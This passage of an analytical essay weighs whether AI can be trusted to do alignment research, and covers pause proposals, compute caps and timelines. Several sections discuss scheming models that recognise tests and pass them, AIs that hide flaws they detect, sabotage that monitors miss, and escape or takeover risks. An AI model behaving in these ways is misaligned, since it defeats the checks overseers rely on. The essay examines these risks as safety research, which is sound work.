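Monitoring for sabotage wouldn't prevent this, because there is no sabotage to find. The researchers might even examine the AI, conclude correctly that it isn't scheming, and trust its answer more as a result. They could ask it to look for flaws in its own proposal, but Wentworth expects it to find arguments that satisfy them more easily than it finds a real solution. If several generations of AI come before superintelligence, each has to both keep the next from causing harm and help it do good research.

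*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI (2026), gives a more detailed version of this worry. It accepts that human research contains mistakes too, but argues that mistakes in AI research will be harder to spot, partly because developers train AI on human approval. This training removes the errors that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss.

A made-up example shows how this could mislead people. Suppose an AI's research contains 80 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 20%. They find 76 errors and miss 24. If training removes each kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, 8 obvious errors and 16 subtle ones remain. Reviewers now find about 10 and miss about 14. The research has improved, but the number of errors they find has fallen by 86%, while the number they miss has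 fallen by only 43%.

Bowkis and colleagues add that people could reach a false conclusion even if every individual study were correct. Suppose a model is equally likely to be scheming or not, and there are five independent tests that a harmless model always passes and a scheming one passes 20% of the time. If the model passes all five, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.03%. But if there is a 10% chance that scheming models can recognise all five as tests, and would therefore pass them all, the chance that the model is scheming is about 9%. Whoever combines the evidence has to estimate that 10%, perhaps without any experiment that measured it.

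Most sciences eventually correct such mistakes. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and they gave up the idea after later experiments and theoretical work. This error did little harm in the decades it lasted. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers might not get a second attempt, because a mistaken conclusion that an AI is safe could lead a company to release it before anyone discovers the error.

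### Replies to Wentworth

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood commented that Wentworth's post described the main limits of control fairly, but he still thought control should receive about a fifth of all safety research effort. He thought stopping early systems from escaping or sabotaging research would be useful in almost any future. He was also enthusiastic about getting good research out of AIs that aren't scheming, though he considered that a separate problem. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that the two had found their real disagreement was over how likely scheming would be in early systems and how hard it would be to fix, but that neither had argued this properly.

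In this exchange, Shlegeris left most of Wentworth's objection unanswered. He gave good reasons to work on scheming, but they don't help a researcher decide whether an honest AI's solution is correct.

One reader asked whether people could judge an AI by its work on problems with checkable answers, such as old puzzles in physics or biology. Wentworth expected the same AI to make real discoveries in those fields and produce slop in alignment, because training rewards correct answers only where people can check them, and elsewhere rewards answers that seem correct. This is plausible, and Kirgis and colleagues found a mild version of the pattern in agents that were excellent at engineering but wrote bad papers. But Wentworth's prediction is about how skills carry over from one field to another, which researchers can study in fields where the answers are already known.

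Another reader thought an AI as good as a human alignment researcher would know when it was producing slop. Kirgis and colleagues' study partly supports this, since its AI reviewers identified many of the real faults. Developers could then use the reviewer to reject bad work even if the author couldn't improve it. However, both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised poor quality or would have rejected any paper.

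In 2023, Leike described a way to test reviewers. Researchers take a piece of work, make a second version with a subtle flaw, and show one of the two to a person who has an AI assistant. They count how often the person finds the flaw. They can also train a copy of the AI to tell the two versions apart, and compare how often it succeeds with how often the assistant mentions the flaw. If the copy succeeds much more often, that would mean the AI can detect problems it isn't reporting.

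Filan worried that people and their AI assistants might together get better at finding criticisms that only sound right. Leike agreed that this was one of the main things to find out. The method also only works if someone can write the flaw, so it may be a poor guide to mistakes that neither people nor AI have thought of.

Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks much of alignment research is ordinary science. Researchers test hypotheses with experiments, and people have a fairly good record of judging such work. AI could do a great deal of it before anyone has to trust AI with the harder questions. Some of that work, such as studying when a model's good behaviour on easy tasks carries over to difficult ones, would improve the methods for checking research, so people could check more of the rest.

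Carlsmith also takes comfort that other industries will struggle to check research done by AI. A drug company that can't tell good research from bad will lose money, so many firms will pay for better ways to check it. The same difficulty could also slow capability research. But he concedes that mistakes may matter less in those fields, and that the solutions might arrive only after AI has begun improving itself very quickly.

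One reader of Carlsmith's essay doubted that any amount of effort on automating alignment research would be enough, because capability research could be easier to automate. Capability researchers can eventually see whether their systems earn money, and they can recover from most failures, whereas alignment researchers have to rely more on human judgement and may not recover from a bad enough mistake. Carlsmith's strategy reduces this disadvantage but doesn't remove it, since some questions will still be hard to check after AI has finished the easy ones.

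### Which alignment problems have checkable answers

Carlsmith divides research by how people judge it. They judge "number-go-up" work by whether a score improved, and normal science by experiments or mathematical proof. They judge conceptual research, such as philosophy or predicting the distant future, mostly by thinking about it, and their record of reaching agreement there is much worse. Bowkis and colleagues similarly distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can verify success, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus.

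Alignment contains problems of every kind:

| Problem | How to check an answer | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce a known fault, such as sycophancy | Test the model before and after, including on tests the method never used | Faults that nobody has measured |
| Build a monitor that catches sabotage | Plant sabotage and count how much the monitor finds | Kinds of sabotage that nobody planted |
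| Explain what one part of a model does | Change that part and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted | Whether the part does something else in other situations |
| Prove that a training method has a certain property | Have a computer verify the proof | Whether that property would make the AI safe |
| Predict the faults of a more capable model | Write down predictions for the next model before training it | Faults that appear only in much more capable models |
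| Decide whether all the evidence together shows that a superintelligence is safe | No safe, direct test | An error in the whole assessment |

The first four rows include a lot of useful work, much of which AI can probably already speed up. Clear measurements also make sabotage harder, because a scheming AI can't easily hide that a score has failed to rise. But a developer can have answers for all four rows and still not know what to conclude in the last row. Bowkis and colleagues note that even apparently crisp tasks involve judgements, such as which behaviour to test for and how to interpret what a model did. An AI that runs thousands of experiments makes thousands of these judgements, and people are unlikely to review them all.

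Some problems have checkable answers that take a long time to get. The five agents working on each failure could test about 150 methods in two days because each training run took only half an hour. Chen and colleagues expect that harder failures may appear only after an agent has been working for days. If each test took three days, five agents in parallel would need about 90 days to try 150 methods. With enough computing power, a developer could test all 150 at once and get results in three days, but then the agents couldn't use what they learned from one method to design another.

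## How much time is needed, and where it could come from

Nobody can add up these delays for alignment as a whole, because nobody has a complete list of the experiments it would take, and researchers still disagree about what they are trying to build. People who estimate how many years alignment will take rely mostly on judgement, and they have different ideas of what would count as finishing.

### Estimates of the time needed

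OpenAI's four-year target for its Superalignment team is probably the best-known timetable for alignment research. The company set it in July 2023 as a goal rather than a forecast. It dissolved the team about ten months later, in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned, so nobody found out whether four years would have been enough. Any such timetable depends on the team staying together.

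In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) considered how much time different levels of political will could provide. In Plan A, strong international cooperation gives researchers ten years. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months, and in Plan D, a small team inside a company works with little support and limited computing power. Greenblatt estimates that the risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with political will and coordination much like Plan A's, so he doesn't think even a very favourable timetable would guarantee safety.

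The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky and Soares's research group, does not say how many years are needed. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. It also expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods. On this view, waiting until 2035 would not help if the methods stayed the same.

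Scott Alexander is much more optimistic. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, he gives a really good version of a plan without a global pause at least a 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect a solution from a lead of six to twelve months. Alexander explained that he puts the overall chance of disaster at 25%, and that a really good plan would be so much better than what he expects that it would reduce the risk to a little less than half of that 25%. He reached the 90% figure by adjusting his overall estimate, without estimating how long any particular task would take.

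Stephen Casper, a computer scientist about to become a professor at the Harvard Kennedy School, works on safeguards for open models, which anyone can download and modify. He told Shapira that if researchers made these safeguards about ten times as resistant to tampering in the next few years, the technical problems of AI safety might be solved well enough for him to work only on governance.

| Who | When | Time | What would count as done | Basis |
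|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2023 | Four years | Solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence | A target |
| MIRI | 2024 | No figure, but more than this decade | Understanding good enough to build superintelligence without disaster | Judgement, from theory |
| Greenblatt | 2025 | From a few months to ten years, depending on political will | Lower risk, with no fixed finishing point | Judgement |
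| Alexander | 2026 | 6–12 months, as Habryka understood him | Avoiding disaster, with a chance of at least 90% | Judgement |
| Casper | 2026 | The next few years | Open models about ten times as resistant to tampering | Judgement |
| Amodei | September 2026 | An "extra year or two" | Keeping AI development under human control | Judgement |

Amodei's figure is time added to whatever developers would otherwise have, so it can't be compared directly with OpenAI's four years.

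EleutherAI's estimate of how fast developers repair known faults is closer to a measurement. If developers halve known kinds of misbehaviour every four months, a thousandfold reduction would take ten halvings, or a little over three years. A millionfold reduction, roughly the minimum Stuart Russell asks for, would take nearly seven. But the estimate covers only faults that people have found and can measure, and nobody knows whether the rate would hold as the remaining faults became rarer.

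### Comparing the need with the supply

AI shortens the ten-year research programme to 2.2 years, because a fifth of the work can't be hurried. Suppose developers have one year before their systems become too capable to control. The programme would then finish about 14 months late. With one extra year, the lower end of Amodei's "a year" or "two", it would still be about two months late. With two extra years, it would finish in time, about ten months early.

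The result depends on three guesses about the research, which don't matter equally:

| Guess | Value in the example | Time needed if the true value is half that | Time needed if it is double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the programme without AI | 10 years | 1.1 years | 4.3 years |
| Share that can't be hurried | 20% | 1.2 years | 4.1 years |
| Speed-up of the rest | 50 times | 2.3 years | 2.1 years |

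The first two guesses matter most because together they determine how many years of work can't be hurried. If that were one year instead of two, one extra year would be plenty.

By the same calculation, a year gained now, before AI can do most of the research, is best spent on work that AI can't speed up. That saves the whole year, whereas doing work that AI will later do 50 times as fast saves only about a week. Work that AI can't speed up might include watching how models behave over months of real use and setting up outside reviews. However, some of the slow work needs more capable models that don't exist yet.

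Nobody knows how long the programme would take. Suppose it is equally likely to need six months, 18 months, 2.5 years, six years or 20 years. A one-year window would then be enough 20% of the time, a three-year window 60%, and a ten-year window 80%. Extending the window from one year to three adds 40 percentage points, while extending it from three to ten adds only 20. Somebody with MIRI's outlook would put most of the probability on the longest times, in which case an extra year or two would hardly help.

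### Capability restraint

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) uses "capability restraint" to mean slowing or stopping the development of more capable AI. Carlsmith treats it as one of three things that developing advanced AI safely depends on. The other two are safety progress, the ability to develop new levels of capability safely, and risk evaluation, the ability to tell how dangerous the next step would be.

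He argues that making each new generation safe takes time, and that people will fail if they don't have enough of it before building the next one. AI researchers would help a great deal, but it would still matter how long they had. He thinks opponents of restraint often avoid this point. If they admit that in some realistic scenarios humanity might survive only by slowing down, and still refuse to prepare for it, then in his view they are planning to let humanity die in those scenarios.

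This is a stronger argument for being able to slow down than for doing so today. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, likewise puts special weight on "building the brakes", so that people can slow AI development if they get stronger evidence that they need to. He considers the idealised case for restraint quite strong, and thinks the hard questions are whether it would work in practice and what harm it might do.

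### A leading company that spends its lead

A company nine months ahead of its competitors can, in principle, pause for nine months without being overtaken, and it doesn't need anyone else's agreement. In the example, though, the research programme would still be about five months short.

Companies have also given up much less time than that. Rodriguez (2026) describes how OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests, after finding that Astra was very good at hacking. She calls the decision expensive and admirable. But she also points out that OpenAI changed its safety rules in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

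Rodriguez expects competitors to gain more from a pause once AI runs the research. If OpenAI stops for a month today, its competitors gain about a month. A competitor whose AI did all its research might make several months' progress in that time and get faster as it went. A lead would shrink just when the leader most wanted to use it. For example, a rival that needs nine months to catch up at today's pace would need only three if its research went three times as fast.

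The leader's own AI could also speed up alignment research, so three months might be worth as much as nine for work that AI can speed up, though still only three for everything else. Greenblatt's summary of Plan C allows for this, with a rapid transfer of the work to AI systems that may be "janky" (roughly put together).

A leader also has to know how far ahead it is. Companies use models internally for months before releasing them, so a rival's latest public model may be a poor guide to its progress. A cautious leader would have to stop early and keep part of its lead in reserve, and might not stop at all if it was too worried about being overtaken.

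### Rules for every company

If all the leading companies slowed down together, none would fall behind the others. In September 2026, Amodei published an essay on how industry and government could pace frontier AI development. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), he proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, capability thresholds and a path to shared standards. The opinion piece calls this a strong baseline but argues that it can't come from one company. Nine of the twelve leading AI companies already had thresholds for when a model needs extra caution, but no common benchmark.

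Many employees of frontier AI companies want something similar. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Mowshowitz, reprints a letter that 1,224 of them signed and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. The signers wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", and that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, which probably helped them get so many signatures.

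One of the two kinds of rule Rodriguez compares is the safety checkpoint. Companies could keep building more powerful models until one reached a dangerous level of capability. They would then have to prove they could control it before making it more powerful. The advantage is that the delay lasts exactly as long as the problem, so a company that can show at once that its model is safe loses hardly any time.

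But somebody has to judge the proof, and the tests used to judge it are getting less reliable as models learn to recognise them. A checkpoint also stops a company only after it has built the dangerous model, and by then someone could steal the model or it might try to escape.

The other kind is a speed limit, such as a slowly rising cap on the computing power a company may use to train one model. It doesn't require agreement on whether a particular model is safe. However, a company with better algorithms can build a more capable model with the same computing power. Rodriguez compares this to limiting a car's fuel while engineers keep improving its engine.

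Carlsmith thinks this problem could limit how long any restraint lasts, because algorithmic research is much harder to monitor than large collections of chips. As algorithms improve, any computing power outside the rules becomes more dangerous. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, an illegal project with 1% of the computing power that a frontier model needs today could build an equally capable model in a little over four years. If restrictions on research cut the improvement to 1.5 times a year, the project would need more than eleven years. An agreement meant to provide Greenblatt's ten years would therefore have to slow algorithmic research as well as limit chips.

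### An agreement between countries

Rules in one country would still leave the others free to continue. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has developed a plan, also called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to slow down. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes some of the rules the plan would need. Chip factories, their customers and the data centres that house the chips would have to register with the government and accept inspections. Owners would need permission to resell chips, and data centres would have to be very secure against cyberattack. Alexander thinks this is closer to ordinary product regulation than to a police state.

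Kokotajlo no longer thinks the agreement has to come first. According to Rodriguez and Cox, he wants the United States to regulate its own companies and then invite China to do the same. One of his proposals would reserve 80% of a company's computing power for serving customers and leave 20% for research and development. He argues that slowing American research would also slow China's, since Chinese progress largely builds on American progress.

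According to the Korea Times, the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, so American rules alone would cover most of it. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, China could make up a fivefold difference in about 18 months. If Kokotajlo is right that Chinese progress draws on American ideas, catching up would take longer, because a slower American industry would produce fewer ideas to copy. An American slowdown might then gain more than a year, but perhaps not ten years.

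An agreement that only stopped progress would be easier to design than one that also let it resume. Carlsmith calls halting progress "red-lighting" and approving the next step once it is safe enough "green-lighting". Countries might have to show each other their algorithms and other secrets to give approval jointly, which they would be reluctant to do. Negotiators could agree to a halt first and settle how to approve further progress later, but they would need those terms quickly if the halt started to fail.

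The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the consultancy Gladstone AI, think a treaty has no chance because the US Senate would have to ratify it. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, they say they expect a deadly accident to bring Trump and Xi together instead. Jeremie Harris gives the example of a month-long power cut that affects 93 million people and kills two million. Even then, he says, the United States doesn't have the technology to check confidently that China has stopped.

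If the brothers are right, a chance to slow down might come with very little notice. Verification tools would then be worth developing even if an agreement looked impossible, since there would be no time to invent them once the chance came. The employees ask for this sort of preparation in their letter.

Other critics of Plan A contradict one another. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, lists objections that neither America nor China would agree to it, that it is far too slow, that it is too fast, and that it is unnecessary because the market can handle alignment. Past cooperation between the two countries is only modest evidence for or against their agreeing to the plan. In November 2024, they agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI, but that meant giving up much less than a lead in AI.

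### Slowing down now or later

Paul Christiano thinks AI developers should probably slow down now. In his November 2026 lectures, he said that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He expects people to be more cautious than that, but still considers the risk exceptionally high. He says that no quantitative model or past record can provide such a number, and that any figure is somebody's subjective opinion.

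In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow. He thought the risk of a takeover in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He doesn't expect progress to slow by itself in time. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him as seeing "really no evidence" that it will within four years.

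Christiano wants companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. He fears that otherwise China could steal a superintelligence while its developers were still building it. They could then no longer afford to slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong. An early pause, on this argument, keeps a later one possible. It is also easier to say when such a pause should end, because a company can hire people to try to steal a model and see whether they succeed. (As Mowshowitz summarises him, alignment should be ready too, which is harder to test.)

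Pausing now could make it harder to pause later. If public support for slowing down lasts only two years, a country that pauses in 2027 may have none left when its models can do most of the alignment research. Christiano's argument about theft is the best answer to this concern, because saving a pause for later is useless if a rival can end it by stealing the model. The case for waiting would be much stronger if companies secured their models without pausing.

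Paul Christiano is not confident that the extra time would produce a solution. He thinks no current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will work out the rest during the rapid progress. His organisation, the Alignment Research Center, is developing a theoretical backup in case today's methods fail. He puts the backup's chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*.

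Several solutions that are each unlikely to work can together offer a fairly good chance of success, as long as they don't all fail for the same reason. If three independent approaches each had a 40% chance of working, there would be a 78% chance that at least one would work. Extra time would help most if researchers used it to develop independent approaches and find out which of them works.

### Whether careful developers should stop alone

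Critics of a unilateral pause say it would leave the field to people who care less about safety. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* describes the usual form of this argument, that superintelligence is inevitable, so it is better for one's own company or country to build it first. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, titled a September post "You can't do safety from second place" (cited in Shapira, 2026, *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*).

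Alexander makes a more careful version of this case in *Against SURA*, where SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". As Mowshowitz quotes it, Alexander's definition covers people who think that a company worried about alignment must stop even if others continue, that its worried employees should quit even if they work on safety, and that a worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if its rivals don't.

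Alexander supports a global pause and considers it the best outcome, but he thinks it probably won't happen. He expects that in many of the futures where humanity succeeds, there is no pause, and companies that understand the danger use current methods well enough for AI to take over alignment research. If those companies stopped and their most worried employees left, less careful people would do the work. He therefore recommends campaigning for a pause while preparing in case it never comes.

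Mowshowitz, who summarises these claims before answering them, thinks Alexander's strongest point is that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so many of the cases where things go well would involve no pause. He agrees, given how uncertain the situation is. He also agrees that if everyone careful stopped, the chances of success without a pause would fall. But he doubts that this settles what one more employee or company should do. Quitting in public can raise the alarm, and he thinks reasonable forms of it probably help even if no pause follows. He rejects the argument that doing something dangerous is fine because somebody else would otherwise do it. He also denies Alexander's claim that the AI safety community has reached a consensus in favour of stopping alone.

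A calculation with invented numbers shows why people who agree on the facts could still disagree about this. Suppose a campaign to stop unilaterally makes a global pause more likely but makes success without a pause less likely:

| | Before the campaign | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a global pause | 10% | 15% |
| Chance of success with a pause | 95% | 95% |
| Chance of success without one, for an optimist | 75% | 70% |
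| Overall chance, for the optimist | 77% | 74% |
| Chance of success without one, for a pessimist | 10% | 8% |
| Overall chance, for the pessimist | 19% | 21% |

The optimist should oppose the campaign and the pessimist should support it, even though they agree on how likely it makes a pause. The pessimist has little to lose if the careful companies leave, because he thinks those companies would probably fail anyway. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how hard alignment would be without a pause, which neither Alexander nor Mowshowitz can measure.

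The effect of quitting is also uncertain. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, and Amodei published his essay on pacing a few days later. But the attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed many people. In *The Curve Bends You*, Mowshowitz credits a combination of the attack, Coxon's resignation and related events with changing the mood at the companies and in Washington. Coxon's resignation may have had a large effect because it came at the right moment, so it is weak evidence of what many more resignations would do.

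### Whether people would use the time well

Extra time helps only if people use it for the right work. Mowshowitz thinks companies now work so carelessly that they would probably fail at alignment even if current methods could succeed when used well. He also reports that people at the leading companies fear progress is too fast for even the first part of their plan, which is to align today's models well enough to trust them with research. A slower pace could relieve that pressure, but it could also let companies move their safety staff to new products unless the rules behind the slowdown prohibited this.

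Carlsmith warns that progress could build up during a pause and then arrive all at once. If a country stopped training larger models for three years but kept doubling its supply of chips each year, it would end the pause with eight times as many chips. Its next model could then be a much bigger jump than any before it, with no smaller steps for people to learn from first. A limit on model size that rises gradually would avoid this better than a complete stop followed by no limit at all.

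He worries most that international restraint would concentrate power and centralise AI development, or would unwisely give up ground to authoritarian states. The blogger tetraspace, in *Alignment to Evil*, has a related fear. Governments would probably run any shutdown, so they would also decide how it ended. They might use the time to set up a project that could solve alignment, but authoritarians might capture it and end up with a superintelligence that obeys them. The post's one consolation is that alignment requires great precision, and authoritarians may not be clever enough for it.

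Casper supports a pause on AI development, but he goes further. He told Shapira that he would also like to halt alignment research that aims to make superintelligent systems "intelligently aligned with their creators' goals". He is relatively unworried about extinction from a rogue superintelligence and puts the chance of doom at 5% to 10%. He worries more about a handful of companies controlling extremely powerful AI while the public grows weaker. If that is the main danger, making a superintelligence obey its creators could increase it.

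Shapira, who thinks alignment teams are doing too little, asked Casper not to add this to the debate. Shapira's frustration is understandable, but Casper's position is less contradictory than it sounds. He spends about half his time on technical safety work, so he isn't against all of it. Safeguards that stop an open model from helping with harmful requests protect the public whoever owns the model, while alignment with a company's goals does so only if those goals are good.

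Casper's position is risky because a pause might end early. If one country withdrew after three years, a world that had followed his advice might have better laws and safer open models, but it would be no closer to knowing how to give a superintelligence safe aims. His advice works best if the pause lasts until people choose to end it, or if superintelligence is further away than Christiano thinks. Anyone less sure that either condition will hold would want some of the time to go to alignment research, along with rules about whose intentions the resulting systems would serve.
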